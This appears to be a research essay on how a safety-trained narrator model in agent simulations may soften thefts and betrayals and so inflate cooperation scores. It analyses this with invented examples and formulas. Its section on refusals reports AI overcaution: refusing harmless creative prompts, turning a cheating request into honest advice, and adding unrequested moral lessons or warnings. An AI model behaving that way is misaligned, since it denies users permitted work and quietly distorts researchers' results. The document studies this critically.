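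Scheming may also be harder to write than a shouting match, because the model has to keep track of what a character knows, what she wants to hide and what she pretends. If difficulty were the main problem, letting a model reason before it answers should help. But in the seven models that Yi and colleagues tested both ways, the villain score was 2.59 without reasoning and 2.57 with it. This counts somewhat against the difficulty explanation, though reasoning could also make a model more cautious and so cancel the benefit. A cleaner test would use good characters who have to deceive, such as a detective working undercover or a friend planning a surprise party. If models played them as badly as they play scheming villains, the problem would be writing deception of any kind.

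Replacing deceit with open aggression could matter as much to a simulated society as removing the offence. Suppose the narrator has Ilse storm into the granary, shout at whoever is there and carry off ten sacks. The number of stolen sacks is right, and a classifier would find plenty of angry sentences. But Marden knows who did it and can demand the grain back. Under Ilse's own plan, Marden would have found one of its own buckles by the door and perhaps punished an innocent neighbour. If the narrator always exposes cheats in this way, the society will look good at enforcing cooperation.

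The narrator could get the same result without changing the theft, by letting a passer-by notice Ilse's trembling hands.

### An automated scorer, and actors instead of narrators

A language model did all the scoring in Moral RolePlay, and Yi and colleagues report no comparison with human readers. The scorer may give villains lower marks for reasons unrelated to the acting. In GLM's version of the tower scene, it deducted four points because Erawan admits to being bored, which it marked as out of character for a paranoid king. A human reader might not have deducted points for that. Yi and colleagues could check for this bias by scoring the original dialogue from the books in the same way. If the villains in the books lost more points than the heroes, some of the decline would come from the scorer.

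A character's fame could also matter. Heroes are often the main characters, so models have probably seen more text about them than about villains who appear in only a few chapters.

The link to safety training is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The test included no base models and no pair of models that differed only in safety training. Yi and colleagues base the link on the Claude models, which are known for strong safety training and rank high as general chatbots, but rank only 10th (Sonnet 4.5) and 16th (Opus 4.1) at playing villains. They conclude that models with strong safety training get disproportionately worse when they play villains. Their detailed results give little support for this. With reasoning off, Claude Opus 4.1's score fell by 0.75 from paragons to villains, but Grok 4 Fast's fell by 0.72 and Qwen3-Max's by 0.71. Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell by 0.64, which was average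 for the seven models tested with reasoning off.

Narrating also differs from acting in that the narrator doesn't have to invent the lie. The player agent has already laid out the plan in its attempt, which should make a faithful resolution easier to write. But unlike an actor, a narrator can decide that the lie fails, and can do so in half a sentence.

Evidence from narrators themselves is mostly anecdotal. In *Static Vs. Agentic Game Master AI for Facilitating Solo Role-Playing Experiences* (Jørgensen, Tharmabalan and colleagues, 2025), twelve people each tried two versions of a single-player game master built with OpenAI's models. One player plotted to betray a pirate crew and keep all the treasure, and the second version carried out the plot. So a post-trained narrator can depict treachery, at least when a human user asks for it. Because assistants learn to do what users want, it is unclear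 whether a narrator would go along as readily with a betrayal attempted by a player agent.

In the first version, players' characters tended to stumble or injure themselves unless the players described an attack in detail. One player complained of tripping when he only wanted to kick a ball. This happened because the system had not worked out who the target was, and players found that the redesigned version handled fights much better. In a log, the failures would look just like a conflict-averse narrator making violence fail. Failed attacks can therefore come from poor software as well as from safety training.

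Narrators seem to have little trouble with open combat when rules decide the result. *CriticaLLM* (Berlaimont, Vanwichelen and colleagues, 2026) presents a game master that chooses each enemy's move and then rolls a 20-sided die to settle the outcome. All nine experienced players who tried it found the enemies' choices credible or fairly credible. The survey did not ask about deceit, where the role-play results would predict a weakness.

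### Refusals, filters and added cautions

Resistance to a scene can take several forms, which call for different remedies. The model may refuse, writing that it will not continue, or separate software may screen the request or the output and block it. The model may also comply but add warnings or change the request without saying so.

Users can easily mistake a filter's block for a refusal by the model. In a test reported in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers gave Claude Opus 5 a set of harmless prompts written to look harmful. A filter blocked 17.4% of them, and the model refused another 6.2%, so nearly three quarters of the apparent refusals came from the filter. If a narrator keeps stopping, a researcher might rewrite its instructions to ask for stark realism, which could change what the model will write but would not switch off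 the filter.

During user tests by Jørgensen and colleagues, the content filters on OpenAI's service interrupted some players' combat scenes, even though the game allowed the fights. They don't report how often this happened. To avoid it, they suggest running a model on one's own hardware without a restrictive filter. In a research simulation, such interruptions would tend to remove the most violent scenes first, so discarding the affected runs could distort the results.

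Filters can also react to harmless content. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (Koenitz, Barbara and Eladhari, 2026) tested AI tools on design tasks for games and interactive stories. Claude Fable 5 refused four harmless creative prompts that had been wrongly flagged as "violative cyber content". The label suggests that a check for hacking misfired, for reasons unrelated to cruelty or betrayal. GPT Image 2, an image generator, refused to draw a map for an escape from a mental hospital. Errors like these would interrupt a simulation without necessarily making it more peaceful.

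Some rejections have nothing to do with safety. In CriticaLLM, a second language model rejects any action that breaks the rules or does not fit the story, and all nine players had this happen. If Ilse tried to fly over the granary wall, for example, a rejection would be correct.

Compliance with added cautions is harder to notice. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, trained small models on 2,400 examples. Half taught the models to handle harmful requests safely, and the rest taught them to answer the acceptable part of a harmless but suspicious-looking request and warn about the remainder. The researchers asked one of these models how a player could use counterfeiting to damage a competitor's brand in a board game about trade rivalry. It suggested lower prices, a wider range of goods and bartering, and warned that dirty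 tactics could make others lose trust in the player.

A player asked how to cheat within a game and received advice on honest trade. An automated judge still recorded the answer as not refused, so a benchmark that counts refusals would score it as a success. If a narrator similarly turned an attempt to cheat into honest trade, it would be softening the scene.

In another example, a prompt asked for a detailed account of a character's fighting techniques in an illegal tournament. The model instead gave writing tips and recommended a "moral" or "redemption" arc for darker stories. The researchers intended some caution here, because the prompt came from a collection of attempts to extract harmful material through fiction. They also trained the model to respond in this style and chose the examples by hand, so the examples do not show how often commercial models do the same.

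The study gives a small example of a habit spreading from one kind of request to another. In the training data, about 65% of the answers to suspicious-looking but harmless requests ended with a line like "I hope this helps". After training, the model ended 20% of its safe answers to disguised harmful requests the same way, while a version trained only on the safety examples never did. The idea that harmlessness training makes fiction milder depends on the same kind of spread.

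### Have refusals become rarer while softening persists?

Outright refusals are rare in the large recent tests that involve fiction, including the story comparison by Russell and colleagues. In *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books*, Yu, Knox and Wang (2026) asked six models a total of 40,800 questions about 400 books. Half the books had been challenged, meaning that someone had tried to have them removed from American schools or libraries. The models refused 30 times (0.07%), but warnings were 8 to 15 percentage points more common for the challenged books. The test covered only questions about existing books, and it is easier to discuss a betrayal in a novel than to write one.

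These studies don't establish a trend because they did not test older and newer models on the same violent or treacherous scenes. Tests of excessive refusal also give conflicting results. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests*, the models refused at most 2.8% of the prompts in XSTest, an older set of harmless questions that contain alarming words. They refused between 15% and 45% of the prompts in FalseReject, a newer and harder set.

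Accounts of real violence can still produce many refusals. *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026) asked models to identify themes in interviews with survivors of gun violence. The models refused 44% of the requests on average, even though the prompts described the work as research. The most common reason was that the descriptions were too graphic. A simulation of gang conflict built on real testimony may produce more refusals than one about pirates.

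The wording of refusals has changed as well. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which studied harmful requests rather than fiction, found that GPT-4o and two Llama models mostly gave short, standard refusals with no reasons. Most of the newer models gave ethical reasons, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 92% of its refusals. This makes automatic checks of a simulation log less reliable. *Door-in-the-Face Requests* searched answers for standard opening phrases and counted refusals in 7.0% of Opus 5's answers, but a judge that read the answers more closely found 11.5%. For GPT-5 mini, the search found 32.8% and the judge 20.9%, because that model often opens with a refusal and then answers anyway. If a narrator did this when a scene called for a theft, it would put an apology into its memory and then describe the theft.

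There is less evidence on whether softening persists in newer models. The main source, Moral RolePlay, predates Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. In *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?*, Li, Qu and Chang (2026) report a small test of a newer model, a preview version of Gemini 3 Flash. In each of 24 writing sessions, they asked for the hero to realise that lying was the only way to save the day, which is close to asking for a story that approves of deceit. In six sessions, at least two of the three raters found that the model had added a moral lesson nobody requested.

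Five of those six were among the 12 sessions on harmless themes, such as making breakfast, and one was among the 12 on dark themes, such as a serial killer. With so few sessions, the difference could be chance. The study's researchers also rated the answers themselves, agreed only moderately, and recorded moral commentary rather than whether the lie worked. If the difference is real, researchers should test narrators on small lies in everyday scenes as well as on murders, because a model may treat an obviously dark story as permission to be dark.

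## How does a narrator's bias change a cooperation score?

A gentle narrator usually makes a simulated society look more cooperative than its members are, but in some simulations it makes them look less cooperative. Researchers compute a cooperation score from events in the simulation, such as how many promises the agents keep or how much grain is left at the end. The narrator's habits can affect this score in several ways, and even without direct measurements, researchers can use simple arithmetic to calculate how large the effects would be for a given amount of softening.

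### Hostile attempts that fail or end in forgiveness

A narrator's bias affects the score most directly when the narrator decides the outcome of an attempted action. For example, if a character named Ilse tries to steal grain and the narrator writes that she loses her nerve, no theft is counted.

Suppose every attempt is either hostile or cooperative, and call the share of hostile attempts d. The softening rate s is the share of hostile attempts that the narrator turns into something milder. The false-hostility rate f is the share of cooperative attempts that it turns into something hostile. Hostile events then come from two sources: the hostile attempts that the narrator leaves alone, d(1 − s), and the cooperative attempts that it spoils, (1 − d)f. Subtracting both from 1 gives measured cooperation:

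C = 1 − [d(1 − s) + (1 − d)f]

In an invented example, the villagers of Oxley and Marden make 100 attempts, 40 of them hostile (d = 0.4). The narrator softens a quarter of the hostile attempts (s = 0.25) and spoils none of the cooperative ones (f = 0). Ten hostile attempts therefore count as cooperative, and C is 0.70 instead of 0.60.

The error is the difference between C and the true share, 1 − d:

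C − (1 − d) = ds − (1 − d)f

Softening therefore distorts the score most in a hostile society, and false hostility distorts it most in a peaceful one. If only 10% of the villagers' attempts were hostile, the same softening rate would add just 0.025 to the score. A false-hostility rate of 5% would then more than cancel it, giving a score of 0.88 where the truth is 0.90. (These numbers are invented too.)

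Studies of simulated users give some reason to expect s to be larger than f. *OmniSimulator* (2026), which trains small models to predict how individual users behave, addresses language models' known tendency to predict too many positive actions. Many of these errors come from overly optimistic expectations, not from misunderstanding the content. A narrator makes a similar prediction when it decides whether a villager accepts an offer, but the study does not cover narrators, theft or violence.

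The formula treats an attempt as softened only if the result no longer counts as hostile in the score. When the narrator has Ilse take one sack instead of ten, a count of thefts stays the same, while a count of stolen sacks falls by 90%. Two researchers using these different counts could read the same log and disagree about whether the narrator had any effect.

Some hostile attempts should fail even under a faithful narrator. Suppose, in the invented example, that a guard at the granary would stop one theft in ten. The score should then be 0.64, because the guard would prevent four of the 40 hostile acts. The narrator's bias accounts only for the rise from 0.64 to 0.70.

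A narrator's bias is more likely to change a plan with several steps than a single act. Ilse has to take the grain, hide it and leave the buckle by the door. If the narrator softens each step a quarter of the time, independently of the others, the whole plan goes through unsoftened in only 42% of cases (0.75³), compared with 75% for a punch. Ordinary mistakes accumulate in the same way. *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (2024) tested GPT-4 on predicting how text-based game worlds change and calculated that an accuracy of 59.9% per step would leave less than a 1% chance of ten correct steps in a row. GPT-4 is an old model, but a better one with a small bias at every step would still change long plans more often than short ones.

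Forgiveness adds another source of error because a narrator that writes a reconciliation often decides for both sides that they agree to it. In *Is this the real life?* (2024), simulated people reached their goals substantially more often when one language model controlled both sides of the conversation. The model had access to what each person privately knew, which real people don't have, and used it early on. A narrator who knows that Oxley is hungry and that Marden has grain to spare could settle their dispute in the same way, even without safety training.

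### Smaller differences between agents

Softening also makes different groups of agents look more alike. Writing T for true cooperation (T = 1 − d), the formula becomes

C = s + (1 − s − f)T

This is a straight line. With f = 0, a society in which nobody cooperates scores s instead of 0, and a society in which everybody cooperates still scores 1. All other scores rise, and those of the least cooperative societies rise most.

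If two hypothetical populations have true cooperation rates of 0.4 and 0.8, then with s = 0.25 and f = 0 they score 0.55 and 0.85. The gap shrinks from 0.40 to 0.30, so a researcher would underestimate how much more the second population cooperates. If every attempt is independent, the researcher would also need about two thirds more attempts to detect the smaller gap with the same confidence.

The order of the two populations stays the same only because both have the same s and f. Suppose that a narrator thwarts half of all quiet schemes but only a tenth of open attacks. A population of schemers with true cooperation of 0.5 would score 0.75, while a population of brawlers with true cooperation of 0.6 would score 0.64, so the less cooperative population would rank higher. The role-play results give only weak support for the idea that models handle deceit worse than aggression, but such a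 difference would distort a ranking of agents more than a high softening rate that applied equally to everyone.

### Thefts that nobody notices

A narrator that records every theft accurately but lets nobody notice it can push the score in either direction.

Suppose that 100 attempts include ten thefts by Oxley's villagers and ten raids by Marden, one in answer to each theft. The 20 hostile acts give a score of 0.80. If the narrator never tells Marden about the thefts, the raids do not happen and the score rises to 0.90. The narrator has lowered d, the share of hostile attempts, without softening any attempt, so comparing attempts with events would reveal nothing.

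Concealment can also lower the score, because people are more likely to cheat when they are less likely to be discovered. Farm workers in rural India, for example, often keep wages up by refusing to work for less than the going rate, so a worker who accepts less is defecting from the group. *Coordination Without Organization* (Breza, Kaur and Krishnaswamy, 2019) reports a field experiment with existing employers in 183 local labour markets there. Only 1.8% of workers were willing to take a job below the going rate when other workers could observe the choice, compared with 26% when others could not.

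If simulated villagers responded like these workers, they would soon steal more if the narrator hid every theft. In the invented example, hiding thefts lowers the score once their number rises from ten to over 20, because the extra thefts then outnumber the raids prevented. The increase Breza and colleagues measured among the workers was about fourteenfold.

Player agents may respond less strongly than the workers in India, who could tell beforehand whether anyone would see their choice. Player agents must learn from experience that nobody in their world notices theft, unless the narrator tells them. A short simulation may therefore show only the lack of retaliation, which raises the score, while a longer one also shows the lack of a deterrent. If the player agents' own training keeps them from ever considering theft, the lack of a deterrent won't change their behavior.

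### Famines and raiders that never arrive

Conflict often starts with something no character chose, such as a drought or a raid by outsiders. When the designer leaves such events to the narrator, the narrator can avoid conflict by not introducing them.

In another invented example, villagers hoard grain in half of their attempts during a famine and in a tenth of them otherwise. If famine strikes in half the rounds, as the researcher intended, 30% of attempts are hostile on average and the score is 0.70. If the narrator brings famine into only a fifth of the rounds, the hostile share falls to 18% and the score rises to 0.82. The score rises even if every attempt and resolution is faithful, because the villagers face less temptation to hoard.

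A narrator that leaves out threats can also make agents less cooperative. Two villages that expect raiders have a reason to pay for a shared watchtower. If no raiders appear for several rounds, both may stop paying, and a score based on contributions will fall. A score based on the villages' wealth may rise at the same time, since they save the cost of the tower and lose nothing to raiders.

A simulated world can be quiet for reasons other than safety training. In the 2024 test, GPT-4 was better at simulating the results of a player's actions than changes that the environment produces by itself. A narrator with this weakness might leave out droughts as often as good harvests, whereas a conflict-averse narrator should leave out mainly the droughts.

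Designers of other simulated environments already try to prevent undue kindness through instructions. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026), which uses language models to imitate the environments in which AI agents carry out tasks, includes a prompt with instructions not to help the agent and to reproduce the failures that would occur in the real environment. Those instructions cover how the world responds to an action, so they would not necessarily make a narrator start a famine that no one had caused.

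### A second model that scores the story

Some scores come from code that counts sacks or coins, and others from a second language model that grades the narrated events. Even a perfect grader would give the softened grain theft a good mark, because it can only judge the event the narrator wrote.

An imperfect grader can add its own error. In the earlier invented society, 40% of attempts are hostile and the narrator softens a quarter of them, leaving hostile events at 30%. If the grader marks a tenth of those as not hostile, it counts only 27% of events as hostile, and the score rises from 0.70 to 0.73. The two biases multiply because a hostile attempt counts only if the narrator keeps it hostile and the grader then marks it as hostile.

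The narrator can make such leniency more likely without changing the outcome. Suppose Ilse steals all ten sacks, but the narrator adds that she weeps with shame on the way home. The tears don't affect a score based on counting sacks, but a model asked to rate how cooperatively Ilse behaved might give her credit for remorse that her player agent never expressed.

Using one model as both narrator and grader saves money but makes the bias harder to notice, because the grader may favor the same outcomes as the narrator. A different grader would help only if its training had not given it the same bias. Code that reads the number of sacks would avoid the grader's bias, but the score would still reflect the narrator's bias if the narrator had already changed the number.

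### A peaceful past

Player agents remember the narrator's softened version of events, so softening in one round can reduce hostility in the next. Vezhnevets and colleagues note in the 2023 Concordia paper that people also infer their own character from their past behaviour, reasoning, for example, "I do this often, so I must like to do it".

Suppose the villagers copy what they saw in the previous round, so that the share of hostile attempts equals the share of hostile events the round before. The narrator softens a quarter of hostile attempts throughout. With these invented assumptions, the society becomes steadily more peaceful:

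| Round | Hostile attempts | Hostile events | Cooperation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% | 70% |
| 2 | 30% | 23% | 78% |
| 3 | 23% | 17% | 83% |
| 4 | 17% | 13% | 87% |

By the fourth round, the score overstates the villagers' original cooperation by 27 percentage points, even though the narrator softens no larger a share of attempts than it did at the start. Scoring attempts instead of events would not remove the error, because the attempts have also become more peaceful. With a faithful narrator, 40% of attempts and 40% of events would have been hostile in every round.

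Real agents would probably copy less completely, because their prompts still include their personalities and goals. If the share of hostile attempts depends half on the villagers' original 40% and half on what they last saw, hostile attempts level off at 32% and the score at 76%.

Research on priming, in which people or agents see a word or story before they make a choice, gives some support for this route. *The Power of Stories* (2025) gave language-model agents shared stories before they negotiated and reports that such stories shape how the agents collaborate and compete. *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) builds on laboratory experiments with public goods games, in which people decide how much to pay into a common pool. The participants paid in more when the researchers called the game the "Teamwork Game" than when they called it the "Taxation Game".

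In other laboratory experiments, the effect of priming faded over several rounds of play. The effect of a single friendly scene at the start of a simulation might fade in the same way. But a biased narrator adds a new friendly scene whenever it softens an attempt, so its influence may not fade.

The player agents' own training could strengthen the effect. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) warns that a "friendly" model may simulate people badly because its answers are unrealistically agreeable. Agents built on such a model might accept a peaceful story more readily than people would. This reasoning isn't based on a measurement, but it suggests that a narrator biased towards peace and agreeable player agents could together produce more peace than the sum of their separate effects.

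In repeated public goods games with people, contributions typically start high and then decline. A common explanation is that people stop contributing when they see others free-riding. A narrator that hid or downplayed free-riding could prevent this decline and make the simulated group appear unusually good at sustaining cooperation.

### Runs that end in a refusal

If a narrator refuses to continue a violent scene, the researcher may discard the whole run. This changes the score even when every remaining run is accurate, because the discarded runs are not a random sample.

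In an invented set of 100 runs, 40 end in betrayal and 60 do not. The narrator refuses to describe ten of the betrayals and the researcher drops those runs. The remaining data contain 60 peaceful runs out of 90, so cooperation appears to be 67% instead of 60%. If r is the share of hostile runs that the researcher drops, and no peaceful runs are lost, the general formula is

C = (1 − d) / (1 − dr)

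Dropping a betrayal distorts the score slightly less than softening it, because a dropped run isn't counted at all, while a softened one is counted as peaceful. If the narrator had instead given the same ten betrayals friendly endings, the score would have been 70 out of 100.

Replacing the missing runs with fresh ones does not solve the problem, because the narrator may also refuse fresh runs that end in betrayal, while peaceful ones are always kept. The completed set of 100 will again contain about 67 peaceful runs on average. Repeating the refused turn from a saved copy of the scene would avoid this selection, if the narrator eventually resolved the attempt faithfully.

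Refusals unrelated to hostility do less harm. If a faulty filter stops a tenth of all runs at random, it should remove about six peaceful runs and four betrayals, leaving about 54 peaceful runs out of 90, which is still 60%. The filter wastes money and time but does not bias the score.

Selection biases long simulations more than short ones. Suppose the narrator has a 5% chance of refusing each time it must describe a hostile act, and runs with a refusal are dropped. A run with one such act will stay in the results 95% of the time, but a run with ten will stay in only about 60% of the time. The most violent societies are therefore the most likely to be missing from the results.

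Reporting the number of dropped runs would at least limit the uncertainty. If 60 of the 90 completed runs were peaceful and another ten ended in refusals, the true share of peaceful runs must be between 60% (if all ten would have ended in betrayal) and 70% (if none would have).

### Strikes, punishments and other useful conflict

Cooperation sometimes requires conflict. When workers strike, they cooperate with one another by confronting their employer, and a worker who quietly keeps working defects from the group. A narrator biased against confrontation could therefore lower the cooperation score by ending the strike.

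Suppose that 60 of 100 workers decide to strike, and that the employer will raise wages only if at least 50 of them strike. The narrator has a quarter of the strikers return to work after a friendly chat with the boss, which leaves 45 on strike. A score based on participation falls from 0.60 to 0.45. A score based on pay falls further, because the strike fails and nobody gets the raise. Any strike that needs a minimum number of participants can fail this way.

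The workers who return to work count towards f in the formula, because the narrator turned their cooperative attempts into uncooperative outcomes. The label "false-hostility rate" fits badly here, since the uncooperative outcome is a polite conversation. The narrator wrongly treated an angry tone as a lack of cooperation.

Whether the bias raises or lowers the score also depends on the settlement. If the narrator has the boss amicably grant the full pay rise, participation still falls but pay goes up. A researcher who measures cooperation by pay would then conclude that the workers had cooperated well, when the narrator had made their employer generous.

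Punishment creates a similar problem. Villagers who fine a thief or refuse to trade with a cheat may be protecting a cooperative arrangement. A conflict-averse narrator might have them forgive the wrongdoer instead, which would make the scene kinder but further theft or cheating more tempting.

Whether softening helps a particular agent depends on how that agent is scored. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose both receive 3 points if they cooperate and 1 point if they defect, while a lone defector receives 5 and the other player receives nothing. A narrator that turns a lone defection into cooperation makes the society look better by raising the average from 2.5 to 3 points, but it lowers the defector's own score from 5 to 3. If both players had tried to defect and the narrator turned both defections into cooperation, each would gain 2 points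 without having chosen to cooperate.

### The 2024 Concordia Contest

In the Concordia Contest, a competition to build cooperative agents, a narrator's bias could have affected scores in several of these ways. A game master turned the agents' attempts into events, and a language model then scored each agent based on those events. The organisers did not compare different narrators, so there is no evidence that the game master was biased.

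The scenarios came from five families, described by Smith and colleagues:

- In **Reality Show**, contestants talk and then commit to choices in games such as the prisoner's dilemma.
- In **Pub Coordination**, friends with different tastes try to agree on a pub, which may unexpectedly be closed.
- In **Haggling**, merchants bargain over the price of fruit.
- In **Labor Collective Action**, workers decide whether to strike against a boss who cuts wages.
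- In **State Formation**, two villages under threat from raiders negotiate an alliance.

The same narrator habit could have different effects across these families. Softening a betrayal in Reality Show could raise the average score, while softening a strike could lower it. An average over all five families could then look accurate because the two errors partly cancelled. Haggling has little violence to avoid, but a prosocial narrator could still help merchants reach a deal that neither had offered.

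Fixed payoffs would remove some of these ways for a narrator's bias to affect the score. A designer would decide in advance how many points each combination of choices is worth, and ordinary code would look up the points. Concordia would allow this through the mix of code and free narration that Vezhnevets and colleagues describe, with code handling the points and the model handling the conversation.

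| Route | Position in the Contest | Effect of fixed payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| The narrator softens a hostile attempt | Open, because the game master decided outcomes | Closed, if code reads the players' choices directly |
| The victim never finds out | Open, because the game master issued observations | Still open, since it affects later choices |
| A threat never appears | Open where the game master controlled the threat | Still open, unless code also schedules the threat |
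| A model scores softened events | Open, because a language model assigned scores | Closed |
| Peaceful memories shape later choices | Open, because agents kept memories | Still open |
| Researchers drop refused runs | Closed for runs with a score of minus infinity | Not affected |

The first row has a condition because agents in Concordia can describe their attempted actions in free text. If a language model has to classify "I'll tell her what she wants to hear" as "cooperate" or "defect", the bias could affect the classification. A multiple-choice decision avoids this.

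The organisers replaced failed scores of minus infinity with the lowest score possible in that scenario, which kept those runs in the data. If a refusal caused such a score, the run would count as a complete failure to cooperate. In the invented example with ten refused betrayals, this gives the correct result of 60 peaceful runs out of 100. But if a narrator refused to describe two allied villages fighting off raiders, counting that run as a complete failure would make the villages look less cooperative than they were. A refusal that entered the story as ordinary text might not produce a score of minus infinity.

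Smith and colleagues rescaled each score so that 0 was the lowest result theoretically possible in a scenario and 1 was the highest. On this scale, agents in the Contest averaged 0.426, with a standard error of 0.005. This does not mean that agents cooperated 42.6% of the time, so the formula for C cannot convert the average into a true cooperation rate. Rescaling would not remove a narrator's bias either, because softening an event changes the score before it is rescaled.

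The low average is weak evidence that the narrator wasn't gentle. The agents might have scored lower if the game master had described every betrayal accurately, or higher if it had let more strikes go ahead. To explain the low average, Smith and colleagues point to selfish decisions, distraction from the task and weaknesses in the underlying language model.

More detailed results are just as ambiguous. Agents scored lower in scenarios that required them to discourage antisocial behaviour, a label the organisers gave to only two families, Reality Show and Labor Collective Action. These low scores don't rule out a conflict-averse narrator, which could make the task easier by removing antisocial behaviour but could also lower scores in a strike.

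The Concordia Contest 2024 used one model, an instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, to keep the competition fair and affordable. A shared narrator can still give some agents an advantage over others. The Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement of the contest lists promise-keeping among the skills tested, and a narrator that quietly repaired broken promises would make it harder to distinguish agents that keep their word from agents that don't.

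Only five agents did significantly better than a simple baseline called the rational agent. This could be because the narrator shrinks differences between agents, or because 25 teams built on the same small model. The published scores are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

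## How much do such simulations overstate cooperation?

Nobody knows how much a safety-trained narrator adds to a cooperation score. No known experiment has varied only the narrator's safety training, and no study has measured how often a narrator softens events.

The most relevant evidence comes from tests of customer-service agents in which language models stand in for the customers. These tests keep the agent fixed and measure how much its score changes when a model plays the customer. An experiment that lets one model write every character's part is slightly less relevant, because it changes what the model knows as well as what it controls. Simulated group chats are less relevant still, since they have no narrator and no outcomes. Games such as the prisoner's dilemma are the least relevant to narrators, because ordinary code works out the results.

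### Customers who are too easy to serve

τ-bench is a test for AI agents that handle customer service for an airline and an online shop. A language model normally plays the customer, following instructions such as "return the air purifier". The agent passes a task if the company's database ends up in the expected state.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play the customers in 165 of these tasks, then gave the same role to 31 language models. The agent was always GPT-5.2. It succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and did better with most of the general-purpose models. Its best result was 77.8%, about 14 percentage points higher than with people.

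When GPT-4o played the customer, it was polite in 49% of its turns, compared with 15% for people. It almost never wrote a turn of three words or fewer, while people did so in 29% of theirs. Simulated customers also made fewer accusations, and some were quick to suggest another approach when a conversation went badly. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" for the agent.

Politeness is only part of what makes the simulated customer easy to serve. In one task, a person returning an air purifier typed only a name and postcode, then a username, and later could not identify the order. The conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences and finished in three. It could copy the details accurately from its instructions, which has little to do with politeness. Zhou and colleagues don't separate the effects of politeness and complete information, so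 the 14 points cannot all count as excess cooperation.

The human figure is also uncertain. Zhou and colleagues collected three separate sets of human conversations and compared success rates on tasks of similar difficulty. The human groups differed from one another by about 8 points on average. Customers simulated by GPT-4o differed from people by just under 10 points, only slightly more than the gap between human groups, while those simulated by GPT-5.1 differed by 17. On the other hand, Zhou and colleagues kept only the conversations in which an automated judge found that the person had played the role properly. Real customers are free to be careless, so they might be harder to serve.

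Four models specially trained to imitate users or people gave the agent a lower success rate than people did. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' poor grasp of complicated instructions. One model sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer-service agent. A lower success rate therefore does not necessarily mean that a simulation has corrected for excess kindness or become more faithful.

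Asking for more realistic behaviour did not work well either. In a small trial with 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration after errors. The share of polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, still far above the 11% for people on the same tasks. Expressions of emotion became rarer, and the average gap in success rates widened from 18 to 29 points.

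The study also bears on simulations in which a second model grades the events. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as more human-like than the human customers did in the same conversations, by 55% of the length of the rating scale. But it was slightly stricter than they were about whether the agent had completed the task. If this holds for simulated societies, an automated grader would be too generous about how a negotiation felt but more reliable about its outcome, such as whether anyone received grain.

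### Changing only the simulated customer

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, come closest to the missing experiment in one respect, because they kept the agent (GPT-4o) fixed and swapped the model it interacted with. They used the 115 online shop tasks.

| Model playing the customer | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% |
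| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% |

A researcher who knew nothing about the customers would have concluded that the agent had improved by up to 9 points. A change of narrator could similarly mislead someone comparing two simulated societies. But these models differ in far more than safety training. Seshadri and colleagues point out that Sonnet 4.5 may be more capable or may have seen the tasks during training, and that they cannot tell these explanations apart.

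They also compared simulated customers with people, and the results were less one-sided. They ran each shop task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, sorted the tasks into six levels by how often the agent succeeded, and took three tasks from each level. On tasks where the agent had succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people in the United States. On tasks where it had never succeeded with simulated customers, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people.

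The second result seems to show that simulated customers can make an agent look worse, though some of it is probably luck. An agent that completes a task one time in five will still fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so the hardest level is likely to include tasks that weren't impossible. Those tasks would also have looked easier in a second run with the same simulated customer. Luck of this kind doesn't explain the result at the 60% level. The average success rate across all the shop tasks was 67.8%, so a second run at that level should, if anything, have produced a higher success rate.

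The levels run from 0% to 100% in equal steps, so the simulated average across them is 50% by design. People in the United States averaged 45.2%, about 5 points lower. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English, almost exactly the simulated average, but only 39.4% of the time with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, so the simulated customers overstated the average for that group by more than 10 points.

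We can't say how much a simulated society overstates cooperation without knowing whose cooperation it is meant to reproduce. The same narrator might be about right for a village where people settle quarrels over tea but badly overstate cooperation in one with a long feud.

### From a customer to a narrator

A narrator has more power than a simulated customer. In τ-bench, software maintains the database, so a patient customer can give the agent another chance but cannot make a failed refund go through. A Concordia narrator that is free to decide outcomes can write that the refund arrived. For this reason alone, a narrator's effect could be larger than 14 points.

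The bias could also make simulations understate cooperation, because these studies measure whether the agent gets what it is after, and a trusting, forthcoming customer helps a swindler as well as an honest agent. Suppose the narrator plays Marden's elder as a background character, and Ilse plans to trick him into giving her the granary key. An elder who behaves like GPT-4o's customers will be courteous, volunteer where the key is and give her a second try when her first story fails. Ilse then gets the grain, which lowers the cooperation score.

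So over-cooperative background characters make the simulated world easy to exploit, while a softening narrator stops anyone from exploiting it. These are different faults, even if the same training produces both, and the customer studies give figures only for the characters.

### One model writing every part

*Is this the real life?* tested conditions closer to a narrator's position, and found that simulated people reach their goals more often when one model controls both sides. It compared three arrangements, with 450 conversations per model in each. In the first, separate agents each knew only their own character's goals and secrets. In the second, the separate agents could also see each other's. In the third, one model knew everything and wrote the whole scene as a script.

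GPT-4 then scored how well the characters had achieved their goals, from 0 to 10:

| Model | Separate agents | Separate agents with shared knowledge | One model writes the script |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 6.95 | 7.45 | 8.44 |
| Mixtral | 7.49 | 8.30 | 8.40 |

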